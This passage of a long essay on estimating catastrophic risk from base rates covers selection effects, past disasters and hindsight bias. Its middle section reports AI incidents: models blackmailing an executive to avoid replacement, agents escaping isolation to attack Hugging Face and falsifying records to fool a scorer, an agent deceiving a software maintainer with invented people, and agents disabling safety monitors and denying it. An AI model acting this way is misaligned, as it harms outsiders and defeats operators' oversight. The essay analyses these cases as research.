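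Davidson's remedy was to base the probability of success in the first trial on loose comparisons, such as how often serious researchers achieve an ambitious goal that they think feasible. If that probability is 1/m, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(m + n). Laplace's rule is the special case in which m is 2. Davidson's central choice for one year of research was 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, up to 2020, this gives 1 in 364 for the next year and about 4 percent for the sixteen years to 2036. Switching from yearly to monthly trials no longer changes the answer, because the first probability is reduced to match the shorter trial. He called the prior semi-informative because it uses some general knowledge about research but no information about how far AI has come.

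He also defined trials by measures other than calendar time. If a trial is a given increase in research effort or computing power, recent years contain far more trials than the 1960s did, because both have grown quickly. This raised his estimates. His central estimate, which combined several definitions of a trial, was 8 percent by 2036.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt raises the same question about disasters in general. World GDP has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before. If the number of catastrophes depends on how many times GDP doubles rather than on how many years pass, the period since 1900 should have had about as many as those nineteen centuries, and future decades should be worse. Steinhardt doubts that his data fit this, but says he would like to see a proper analysis.

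Applying Davidson's formula to threatening inventions helps explain the disagreement about past technologies. Someone who would have given the first such invention a 1 in 2 chance of ending humanity should, after 81 harmless ones, give the next a 1 in 83 chance. Someone who would have said 1 in 1,000 should now say 1 in 1,081, which is almost the same. The clean record therefore greatly lowers the estimate only for people who would have started with a high one, and hardly anyone who worries about AI ever thought the steam engine had an even chance of killing everyone.

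### Three jumps in growth

Robin Hanson's class of growth jumps has the opposite problem, because it contains occurrences but very few. In a 2000 paper, he found that a handful of periods of steady exponential growth fit the long history of world output well. Each period multiplied output by a few hundred and grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. From this he estimated when the economy would begin to double every week or two. Multiplying output by a few hundred takes about eight doublings, or 120 years at fifteen years each, so the industrial period should give way to something faster within a century or so. Unlike most base rates in this debate, these numbers lead to a dramatic conclusion without any assumption about how AI works.

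But the doubling times that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over, for animal brains, hunters, farmers and industry, contain only three jumps, in which growth sped up by factors of about 150, 270 and 57. If these are independent draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is a generous assumption, a standard calculation gives a 95 percent range for the next jump of between 3-fold and about 6,000-fold. Starting from a doubling time of fifteen years, the economy could next double anywhere from every five years to every 21 hours. The three cases support the claim that growth can speed up a lot, but they barely narrow down how much it will speed up next time.

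Even the count of three jumps is debatable, because the growth of animal brains is not economic output, and leaving it out removes one of them. The class also does not bear directly on unauthorised action, since an economy that doubles every month could be under human control or not. It is most useful for challenging the assumption that the growth rates of the past century must continue.

### Records that only survivors can read

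The observation selection effect that casts doubt on the record of failed doom prophecies also applies to every count of past human extinctions. However high the risk was, the count must be zero, because an extinction would have left no people to count it. If this makes the record worthless, then the formulas for estimating a probability from zero events in n trials are also worthless for estimating extinction risk.

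Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that Earth's survival so far does not show that cosmic disasters are rare. If intelligent observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, they will all find that their planet has survived at least that long, even if disasters sterilise the typical neighbourhood every thousand years. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the dates at which planets form, instead of Earth's survival, to work out a limit on how often cosmic disasters happen.

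In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the worry to disasters that people might survive. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could have observed, and argue that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Each period therefore has a 50 percent chance of no eruption and a 5 percent chance that the volcano erupts and humanity survives. Of the periods that humanity survives, only 5 in 55, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. Survivors would infer a rate of 1 in 11 from the geological record, when the true rate is 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they say, we should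 have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that a record of few eruptions is still evidence of low risk, even though only survivors can observe it. He agrees that survivors on a dangerous planet will usually find fewer past eruptions than the true risk would predict. But hardly anyone survives on a dangerous planet, so people who find few eruptions are probably not on one. He calls overlooking this a form of base-rate neglect, like that of a doctor who considers a test's accuracy but forgets how rare the disease is.

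In a thought experiment, a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods on each of a million dangerous planets, and in 1 period in 11 on each of a million safer ones. After eleven periods, about 5,400 dangerous planets and 386,000 safer ones will have had exactly one eruption, a ratio of 1 to 72. If each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, inhabitants survive on about 540 of those dangerous planets and 38,600 of the safer ones, still a ratio of 1 to 72. Inhabitants who find one eruption in their planet's record should therefore think that they are on a safer planet, exactly as they would if eruptions were harmless, because their survival adds no evidence beyond the number of eruptions.

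A fishing net illustrates the intuition behind the anthropic shadow. If the net has six-inch holes, catching no small fish is no evidence that the pond lacks them. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes would themselves be evidence that there are no small fish. Likewise, humanity's long survival is evidence about the risks it faced, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's history from a safe distance. Her existence never depended on our volcanoes, so no selection effect distorts her estimate. She and a human know the same facts about the Earth, and Thomas sees no reason for the human to reach a different conclusion merely by adding "and I am the one on Earth". A forum user had made much the same argument two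 years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using an example in which the colour of a planet's sky took the place of survival.

Thomas admits that his analysis relies on a disputed principle. If Jacob knows that the world contains either 10 people or 100, but not which of them he is, then learning that he is Jacob should make him lean towards the world with 10, where he had a better chance of being Jacob. Disasters affect how many people ever live, so such reasoning can make them seem more likely than the record suggests. Thomas thinks that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and that nobody should have to rethink the odds of a coin toss because it might affect how many people are born later. He would accept whatever this implies for the strange case of someone who has no idea who he is. His choice seems sensible, but philosophers who prefer to start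 from the strange case can reject it without making a mathematical error.

If Thomas is right, some of the corrections for selection effects made estimates worse. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95 percent confidence that the typical interval between cosmic disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas starts from the absence of any such disaster here in the 13.7 billion years since the universe began and applies the rule of three, which gives an interval of at least 13.7 divided by 3, or about 4.5 billion years. He also defends using humanity's 200,000 years of survival, without a correction, as evidence about natural extinction risks. An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would have given humanity less than one chance in a million of lasting that long.

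Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates that it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would leave millions of years. But he argues that a disaster may be long overdue, in which case a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts a balloon. Thomas's analysis gives no reason to expect this, because a planet that has been stable for a very long time is probably a stable planet. People could still disturb the climate or the atmosphere in ways that have no parallel in the geological record, which is a reason for concern even without an anthropic argument.

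Selection can also put disasters into a record. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that the impact associated with the end of the dinosaurs could have led to human beings only if its size fell within a narrow range. Our ancestors' history would then contain a giant impact even if such impacts are very rare.

### Disasters that leave witnesses

Forecasters who are unsure about this can use records that are not biased by the fact that humanity survived, such as records of disasters that killed many people but could not have killed everyone. Steinhardt compiled a list of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters and found 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, or about 2 percent a year. Disasters that killed at least 10 percent were about a tenth as frequent, which implies a roughly 5 percent chance of one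 in the next 25 years.

All of the disasters above the 1 percent threshold were epidemics, wars or famines, and Steinhardt doesn't consider technology the direct cause of any of them. He concludes that being a new technology isn't enough to put something's risk far above the base rate. But he thinks the list also shows what to look for, since a worldwide disaster must either start at that scale or have some means of spreading. Epidemics spread because germs copy themselves, and wars spread because groups of people coordinate. AI systems can copy themselves and may learn to coordinate, unlike almost all earlier technologies. Counting past disasters gives a 5 percent chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and Steinhardt's own judgement is that AI adds another 10 percentage points.

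Extending his curve to extinction shows the limits of this method. Each tenfold increase in the death toll makes a disaster about ten times rarer, so a disaster that killed everyone would have a 0.02 percent chance of occurring each year. Over 200,000 years, that would mean about 40 extinctions. If survival counts as evidence, the curve must drop steeply somewhere between disasters that kill 10 percent of people and those that kill everyone, at least for the conditions in which most of our ancestors lived. Partial disasters can help estimate the risk of other partial disasters, but they are a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

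Other species provide a second kind of record because we can observe their extinction, unlike our own. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Freitas-Groff cites annual extinction rates from Toby Ord, based on how long our extinct relatives lasted, that range from about 1 in 1.7 million for *Homo erectus* to 1 in 200,000 for the Neanderthals. Over fifty years, these rates give a chance of between 0.003 and 0.025 percent. They agree well with the estimate from our own survival, which offers some reassurance that selection has not badly distorted that estimate. But these are mostly natural risks, and none of these relatives faced risks from technology it had built.

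For AI, the selection effect would hide only a machine revolt that killed everyone. The record could still include a revolt that failed or left survivors, or a smaller case such as a machine locking its owner out of one factory. People can count such cases whether or not Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow.

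## The record of machines acting against their operators

Until recently, the history of technology included many accidents and cases of misuse but no clear example of unauthorised action, where a machine pursuing a goal does something its operators did not permit.

Some accidents look like disobedience at first, and how the machine responded when somebody blocked it can help tell the two apart. A faulty machine stops or repeats the same action, while one working towards a goal may find another way to reach it.

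### A worm, a missile battery and an airliner

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He apparently wanted to show how weak the network's security was. The program checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris expected some administrators to make their computers falsely answer yes, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. At that rate, copies piled up until the computers could barely run. By a common but rough estimate, the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. It injured nobody, though universities and military sites lost days of work. Releasing it was misuse, and the scale of the damage was an accident. The worm had no goal, because it could only try the ways into a computer that Morris had written for it, and it stopped spreading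 once administrators closed those.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an incoming missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, trusted the software and fired, killing both men on board. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American Navy jet that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. A panel of the US Defense Science Board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust it. In both cases the system's rule for recognising missiles gave the wrong answer, which is a different failure from a machine turning on its own side.

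The Boeing 737 MAX comes closest to a machine acting against its operators. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor gave a false reading. The pilots pulled the nose up more than twenty times, and each time the software pushed it down again, until the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed another 157.

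The Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the motor that the software controlled. While the power was off, the software did nothing to restore it. Unable to move the tail by hand at that speed, the pilots turned the power back on, and the software pushed the nose down again. The software responded to a trigger and had no representation of the pilots as an obstacle.

Machine learning produced some cases that are harder to classify. About a decade ago, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly because this scored more points than finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. The program found the strategy itself, which Boeing's software could never have done, but nobody had forbidden it. The fault lay in the instruction, as in Wiener's bottle factory, though on a smaller scale.

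### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately harms the organisation it works for. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies, giving each the job of reading a fictional firm's email and letting it send messages without approval. In the best-known version, the model was told to serve American interests. It then read that the firm was abandoning that aim and that an executive would replace the model later that day with a system with the opposite goals. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair.

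Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80, GPT-4o in 15 and Llama 4 Maverick in none. In a version where the model had no assigned aim and its replacement would share its goals, Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86 runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict over goals. In a separate scenario, a supposed competitor asked for secret blueprints, and every model leaked them at least occasionally if its goal conflicted with the firm's, even though it was in no danger of replacement. Rules against leaking secrets or using private affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent and its leak rate from 96 to 75 percent.

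These high rates aren't estimates of how often models blackmail people. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of their own Claude models misbehave more often. They also removed honest alternatives, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. They made the affair prominent, which may have suggested to the models that they were meant to use it. Like Miller's list of nine treacherous armies, the experiments show that betrayal can happen but not how often it does. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

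To check whether the models were only playing along with an obvious fiction, Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it called the situation a test 65 percent of the time and used blackmail in 6.5 percent of those runs. It called the situation real 21 percent of the time and used blackmail in 55 percent of those. This is some evidence that the artificial setting made the model behave better, not worse. But Anthropic acknowledges that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The model may also have been more likely to call the situation real when it was already heading towards blackmail.

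### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them as agents, programs that work through a long task by themselves, and kept each one in a sealed environment without access to the internet or other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of this activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had not intended to release and was running with fewer safeguards than its public products.

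The trouble had begun in May, when an agent in training left a note on a shared internal system asking others for a missing file. Agents gradually turned that system into a message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the system's collapse in early July did not know about the board. Their staff closed a security hole and rebuilt the system, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages. By 8 July agents had set up a new board and found new ways onto the internet. When their operators blocked one route, the agents found another, which the 737 MAX software never did.

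OpenAI let three outside researchers examine more than a thousand transcripts. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

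OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents quickly found a shortcut to the answers, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that its automatic scorer would reject an answer reached by cheating. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked in order to fool it, hoping that material on Hugging Face would help. Wijk and colleagues found that understanding the scorer seems to have mattered more to the agents than finding answers, the motive described in early coverage such as Fortune (2026). OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

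The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognised the attack was out of bounds. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because of the goal. Another paused because its instructions did not cover harming a real company, then resumed when another agent posted permission. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90 percent joined in. A few refused, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

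The transcripts contain little sign of hostility to people. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents put considerable work into falsifying records of what they had done in order to deceive the scorer, but Greenblatt, summarising the findings, reports that they rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The agents weren't simply doing their assigned tasks, though. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group.

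This was unauthorised action rather than another faulty instruction, even though OpenAI's test had supplied the original goal. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, and they got around the isolation to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. Similarly, an accountant who forges invoices to meet the firm's profit target does so deliberately, even though the firm set the target.

The three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI, which chose what data to share and could remove non-public information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the later intrusion into the company's own systems.

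### Real companies in a simulated test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes six runs in which a Claude model broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each run, the model's task was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of data. The model was told that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

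The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

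Anthropic classes these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. This seems fair for the research model, which mistook a real company for part of the exercise and stopped when it noticed the mistake. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model noticed that the company was real and continued. In two of its runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but this was a bad argument and didn't give it permission.

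Anthropic later searched far more widely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company discovered one more case in August, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems in January. Anthropic reports finding nothing else as serious. The search helps to establish how rare such behaviour is, but Claude did much of the reading, so its results depend on an AI model's ability to recognise misconduct by related models.

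### Fake people and a real programmer

A case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is harder to explain by a mistaken belief about the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released in August, covers 122 runs of a test in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

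In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a public software project, then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, which later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

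AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone. It thinks the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence at a hard task, which faulty instructions sometimes made harder by leading the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name suits a system that tries to grant a wish by means the wisher would never have accepted.

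AISI could not establish when the agent realized it was dealing with real people. Anthropic's own review of the case, published on 23 October, makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers did not reliably stop it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

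More disclosures followed in the autumn. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics in June, though it reached no personal information. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, while making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam. The false tip is the easiest of these incidents to read as an accident, since the model may have filled in the form without understanding what it was for.

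In August AISI had seen no clear sign of such behaviour outside testing, but by October there was one. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes how two agents switched off or weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work at OpenAI, and how one of them then denied it.

### Cases without a rate

Machines have now taken unauthorised action against outsiders or against their instructions. Anyone who finds the historical record reassuring can therefore claim only that no machine has done so on a scale that people could not reverse. That is still true, and it was always the most important claim, but it is less reassuring without the broader claim that machines never act this way. A record with no disobedience of any kind would have suggested that the danger was imaginary.

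As with threatening inventions, any base rate calculated from the new cases depends almost entirely on what counts as a trial.

| Runs counted | Number | With unauthorised access or action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web's figure for Anthropic's wide search | about 481 million | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million |
| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's test, all seven models | 122 | 10 runs | 1 in 12 |
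| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 runs | 1 in 5 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 25 million, even though there is no disagreement about what happened. A run is weak evidence of good behaviour if the model had no opportunity to misbehave, and that was probably true of most of the 481 million transcripts. The AISI test gave agents a hard task, an open internet connection and no filters, so it is better evidence of what some models do when tempted, but worse evidence of how often models are tempted. The runs also weren't independent, because agents in the AISI test and on OpenAI's message board found one another's work and built on it.

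None of these figures measures the chance of a catastrophe. Estimating that would require knowing how often an unauthorised action grows into something people can't stop, and so far none has. If one counts a dozen separate incidents, all contained, the reasoning behind the rule of three leaves room for any chance from zero to 22 percent that the next incident escapes control. The dozen also involved the models of 2026, in places where people could still shut them down, so their containment is weak evidence about more capable models.

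Containment also varied in quality. AISI stopped its test on 28 July, within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been at work since the 25th. The last barrier in that test was a volunteer who read the code carefully. OpenAI needed about a week to link the attack on Hugging Face to its agents.

### Warning shots and security lapses

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. On this reading, the damage matters less than the agents' behaviour. They recognised a limit, worked around it, recruited others and tried to hide what they had done, without any human telling them to. More capable agents could do the same more successfully.

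Critics of the industry blame many of the incidents on security lapses by the companies, the Associated Press reports, and there is a lot of evidence for this. Anthropic and its contractor had failed to check whether the test machines could reach the internet. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its test in real time. OpenAI had left off safeguards that it uses for its customers, and when it later ran the same kind of test with its public ChatGPT setup, attempts to compromise its systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI had used the investigation to improve the monitors' detection of such behaviour. Even so, ordinary precautions would probably have prevented much of what happened.

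A failure with an ordinary remedy can still reveal something new. A security lapse can explain how a model was able to break in, but not why it tried. Before these models, a company that mistakenly left a test program connected to the internet could expect little to happen, because the program would not look for companies to break into. AISI says that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

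Like the boiler explosions that led to safer boilers, these were failures that society could survive and engineers could trace to a cause. People who expect society not to survive the first serious failure should give this more weight. But an AI system, unlike a boiler, may find a way around a repair, and OpenAI's repair of 5 July held for about three days. Engineers can still get ahead of such a system, as they do with human attackers, but they have to correct its behaviour as well as close the security holes. The evidence that they are succeeding is mixed. Anthropic's most recent model was the one that stopped when it saw that its target was real, though three incidents are too few to show a trend. OpenAI, on the other hand, delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

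Investigators could trace the causes largely because the agents wrote out their reasoning. Agents on the message board worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it. One agent wrote about whether its thoughts were "necessarily logged" and kept planning to fake the evidence. If later models learn to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, engineers will have much less evidence about what caused the next failure.

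## How hindsight distorts judgements of prevention

Anyone who knows about the attack on Hugging Face can see that the agents' earlier messages were a warning. An OpenAI team noticed some of them in May, but there was no attack yet to connect them with. Judging the team's response fairly requires working out how alarming the messages looked at the time, which people are bad at doing.

Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. This tendency is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the research, gives the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had about a 60 percent chance of becoming president. After Obama won in November, the voter concluded that the chance in August had been at least 80 percent.

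Hindsight can distort judgements of prevention in either direction. After a disaster, people may think a precaution nobody took was obviously necessary, and after a quiet year they may think one that somebody took was a waste of money. Psychologists know much more about how people judge after a disaster than after a quiet year.

### A war with four endings

The classic experiments on hindsight are in the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events. One described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. The students estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace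 settlement, and a stalemate without one.

Some students read only the account. For the others, Fischhoff added a sentence about how the war had ended, with a different ending for each of four groups, so three of the groups read something false. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered four events, students gave an outcome a higher chance if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

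The ending also changed which details seemed important. Students who believed the British had won thought it mattered a good deal that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered less. Fischhoff suspects that people fit an outcome into everything else they know about an event so quickly that they don't notice.

Learning from an outcome can be reasonable, though. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won might conclude that mountains help defenders more than the account suggested. So Fischhoff gave another 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely, on average, than students who had never read it. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered. Students who knew the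 ending guessed 8.7 points higher than students who didn't. Both experiments asked what someone without the ending would think, so new insight into mountain warfare can't justify the higher answers.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if knowing made no difference. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for trivia questions. *The hindsight bias*, an earlier meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), also found a small effect and estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 percent of people, depending on the task and on what they learned about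 the outcome.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) found a clear effect among 890 people, but FORRT's list of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also includes two later attempts that failed. The 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues reviewed outweigh these two failures, although 83 of the 95 were published, and journals tend to prefer positive results.

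The bias may also be less general than psychologists have assumed. Rubin describes a study in which Blank and colleagues asked 351 researchers at conferences how much they had expected their own results. Those who had put their research plans on record beforehand gave much the same answers as those who hadn't, even though people without a record should find it easier to fool themselves about what they expected.

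### Judging a decision by its result

Suppose a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate this decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

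The students showed outcome bias, judging the quality of a decision by a result the decision maker could not have known. Hindsight bias does not explain the difference, because the students knew the risk had been 8 percent. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that the result affected the ratings.

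Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to prevention. A man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $300. When he took the $200, students rated his choice 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. Someone who pays for a precaution also gives up money to avoid a gamble, and may get less credit once people know the gamble would have turned out well.

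Outcomes are fair evidence when they reveal something about what the decision maker knew. If outsiders know nothing about how engineers came to approve a space shuttle launch, an accident is a good reason to suspect that the engineers decided badly. But once an inquiry has established everything the engineers knew, the accident is no further evidence against them. Judges often have to decide whether an outcome is fair evidence in this sense, and *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticizes their approach as "scattershot".

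### The drawbridge at Duluth

Under a common American rule, people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the possible damage multiplied by its probability. A court is supposed to use the probability as it looked before the accident, but it hears the case only because the accident happened.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how well people manage this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They played half-hour recordings with slides to 76 Stanford students. In the story, the city of Duluth has a new drawbridge. An operator on duty all winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood by raising the bridge if ice or debris jammed under it. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator is worth hiring if the chance of a flood is above 10 percent a year.

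Two groups of students heard practically the same evidence from witnesses. One group heard it at a planning meeting that took place before any flood, and 6 of these 25 students (24 percent) thought the city should hire the operator. The other group heard it at a trial, after the city had hired nobody, a barge had jammed under the bridge, and a bakery had flooded. Of these 51 students, 29 (57 percent) thought the city should have hired the operator.

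A small change in the estimated probability produced this large change in verdicts. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report imply that the students put the annual chance of a flood at about 9 percent in the planning meeting and about 13 percent in the trial, which was enough to cross the 10 percent threshold. When the case for a precaution is close, a modest bias can decide it. The size of the change in verdicts is uncertain, however, because with so few students the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 54 percentage points.

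The evidence in the recording seems to support the judgement of the students at the planning meeting. The river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8 percent, and a flood probably needed a jam under the bridge as well. But Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate the chance of anything that hasn't happened yet, so these students may still have been the ones who were wrong.

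Warning people about the bias made almost no difference. When the judge reminded the students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out, 56 percent found against the city, compared with 58 percent in the version without the warning. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects. The few successful attempts that Kamin and Rachlinski mention required people to give reasons why something else might have happened. A forecast written down beforehand is better still, because nobody has to reconstruct it.

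Kamin and Rachlinski expect that people who fear verdicts biased by hindsight will spend too much on safety. But potential defendants have this incentive only if a disaster would leave somebody able to sue.

### When nothing happens

Suppose instead that Duluth hires the operator for $100,000 and the winter passes without a flood. A council member then asks what the money was for. Successful prevention leaves little damage, so the danger looks small in hindsight, an effect called the preparedness paradox. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) applies the same idea to people who give warnings: "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". It mentions a critic who dismissed 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as exaggerated, even though governments had acted on them.

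Examples like this are easy to find, but researchers seem to have done few direct tests. The most relevant is *Intuitive Judgments of “Overreaction” and Their Relationship to Compliance*, which reports four studies. The first three found that people judge a measure to be an overreaction if the harm was unlikely, but also if the measure prevents it. In the fourth, a survey of 450 Americans about COVID-19, people who thought the official response was an overreaction were less likely to comply with it. SSRC's *When You Do It Right, It Looks Like You’re Overreacting*, an essay on this research, says that the earlier studies used hypothetical scenarios and that people make such judgements by imagining alternative events.

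This is weak evidence for the preparedness paradox. Someone can call a measure excessive and still believe the danger was serious. The survey also can't show that judging the measures excessive made people ignore them, since people who disliked the measures may have looked for a reason to call them excessive.

Some indirect evidence suggests that when an event doesn't happen, its absence looks inevitable afterwards. Shortly before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. The same people later tried to recall their answers. For events that had not occurred, they remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had. But nobody had been working to prevent those events, so the study doesn't show how people judge prevention.

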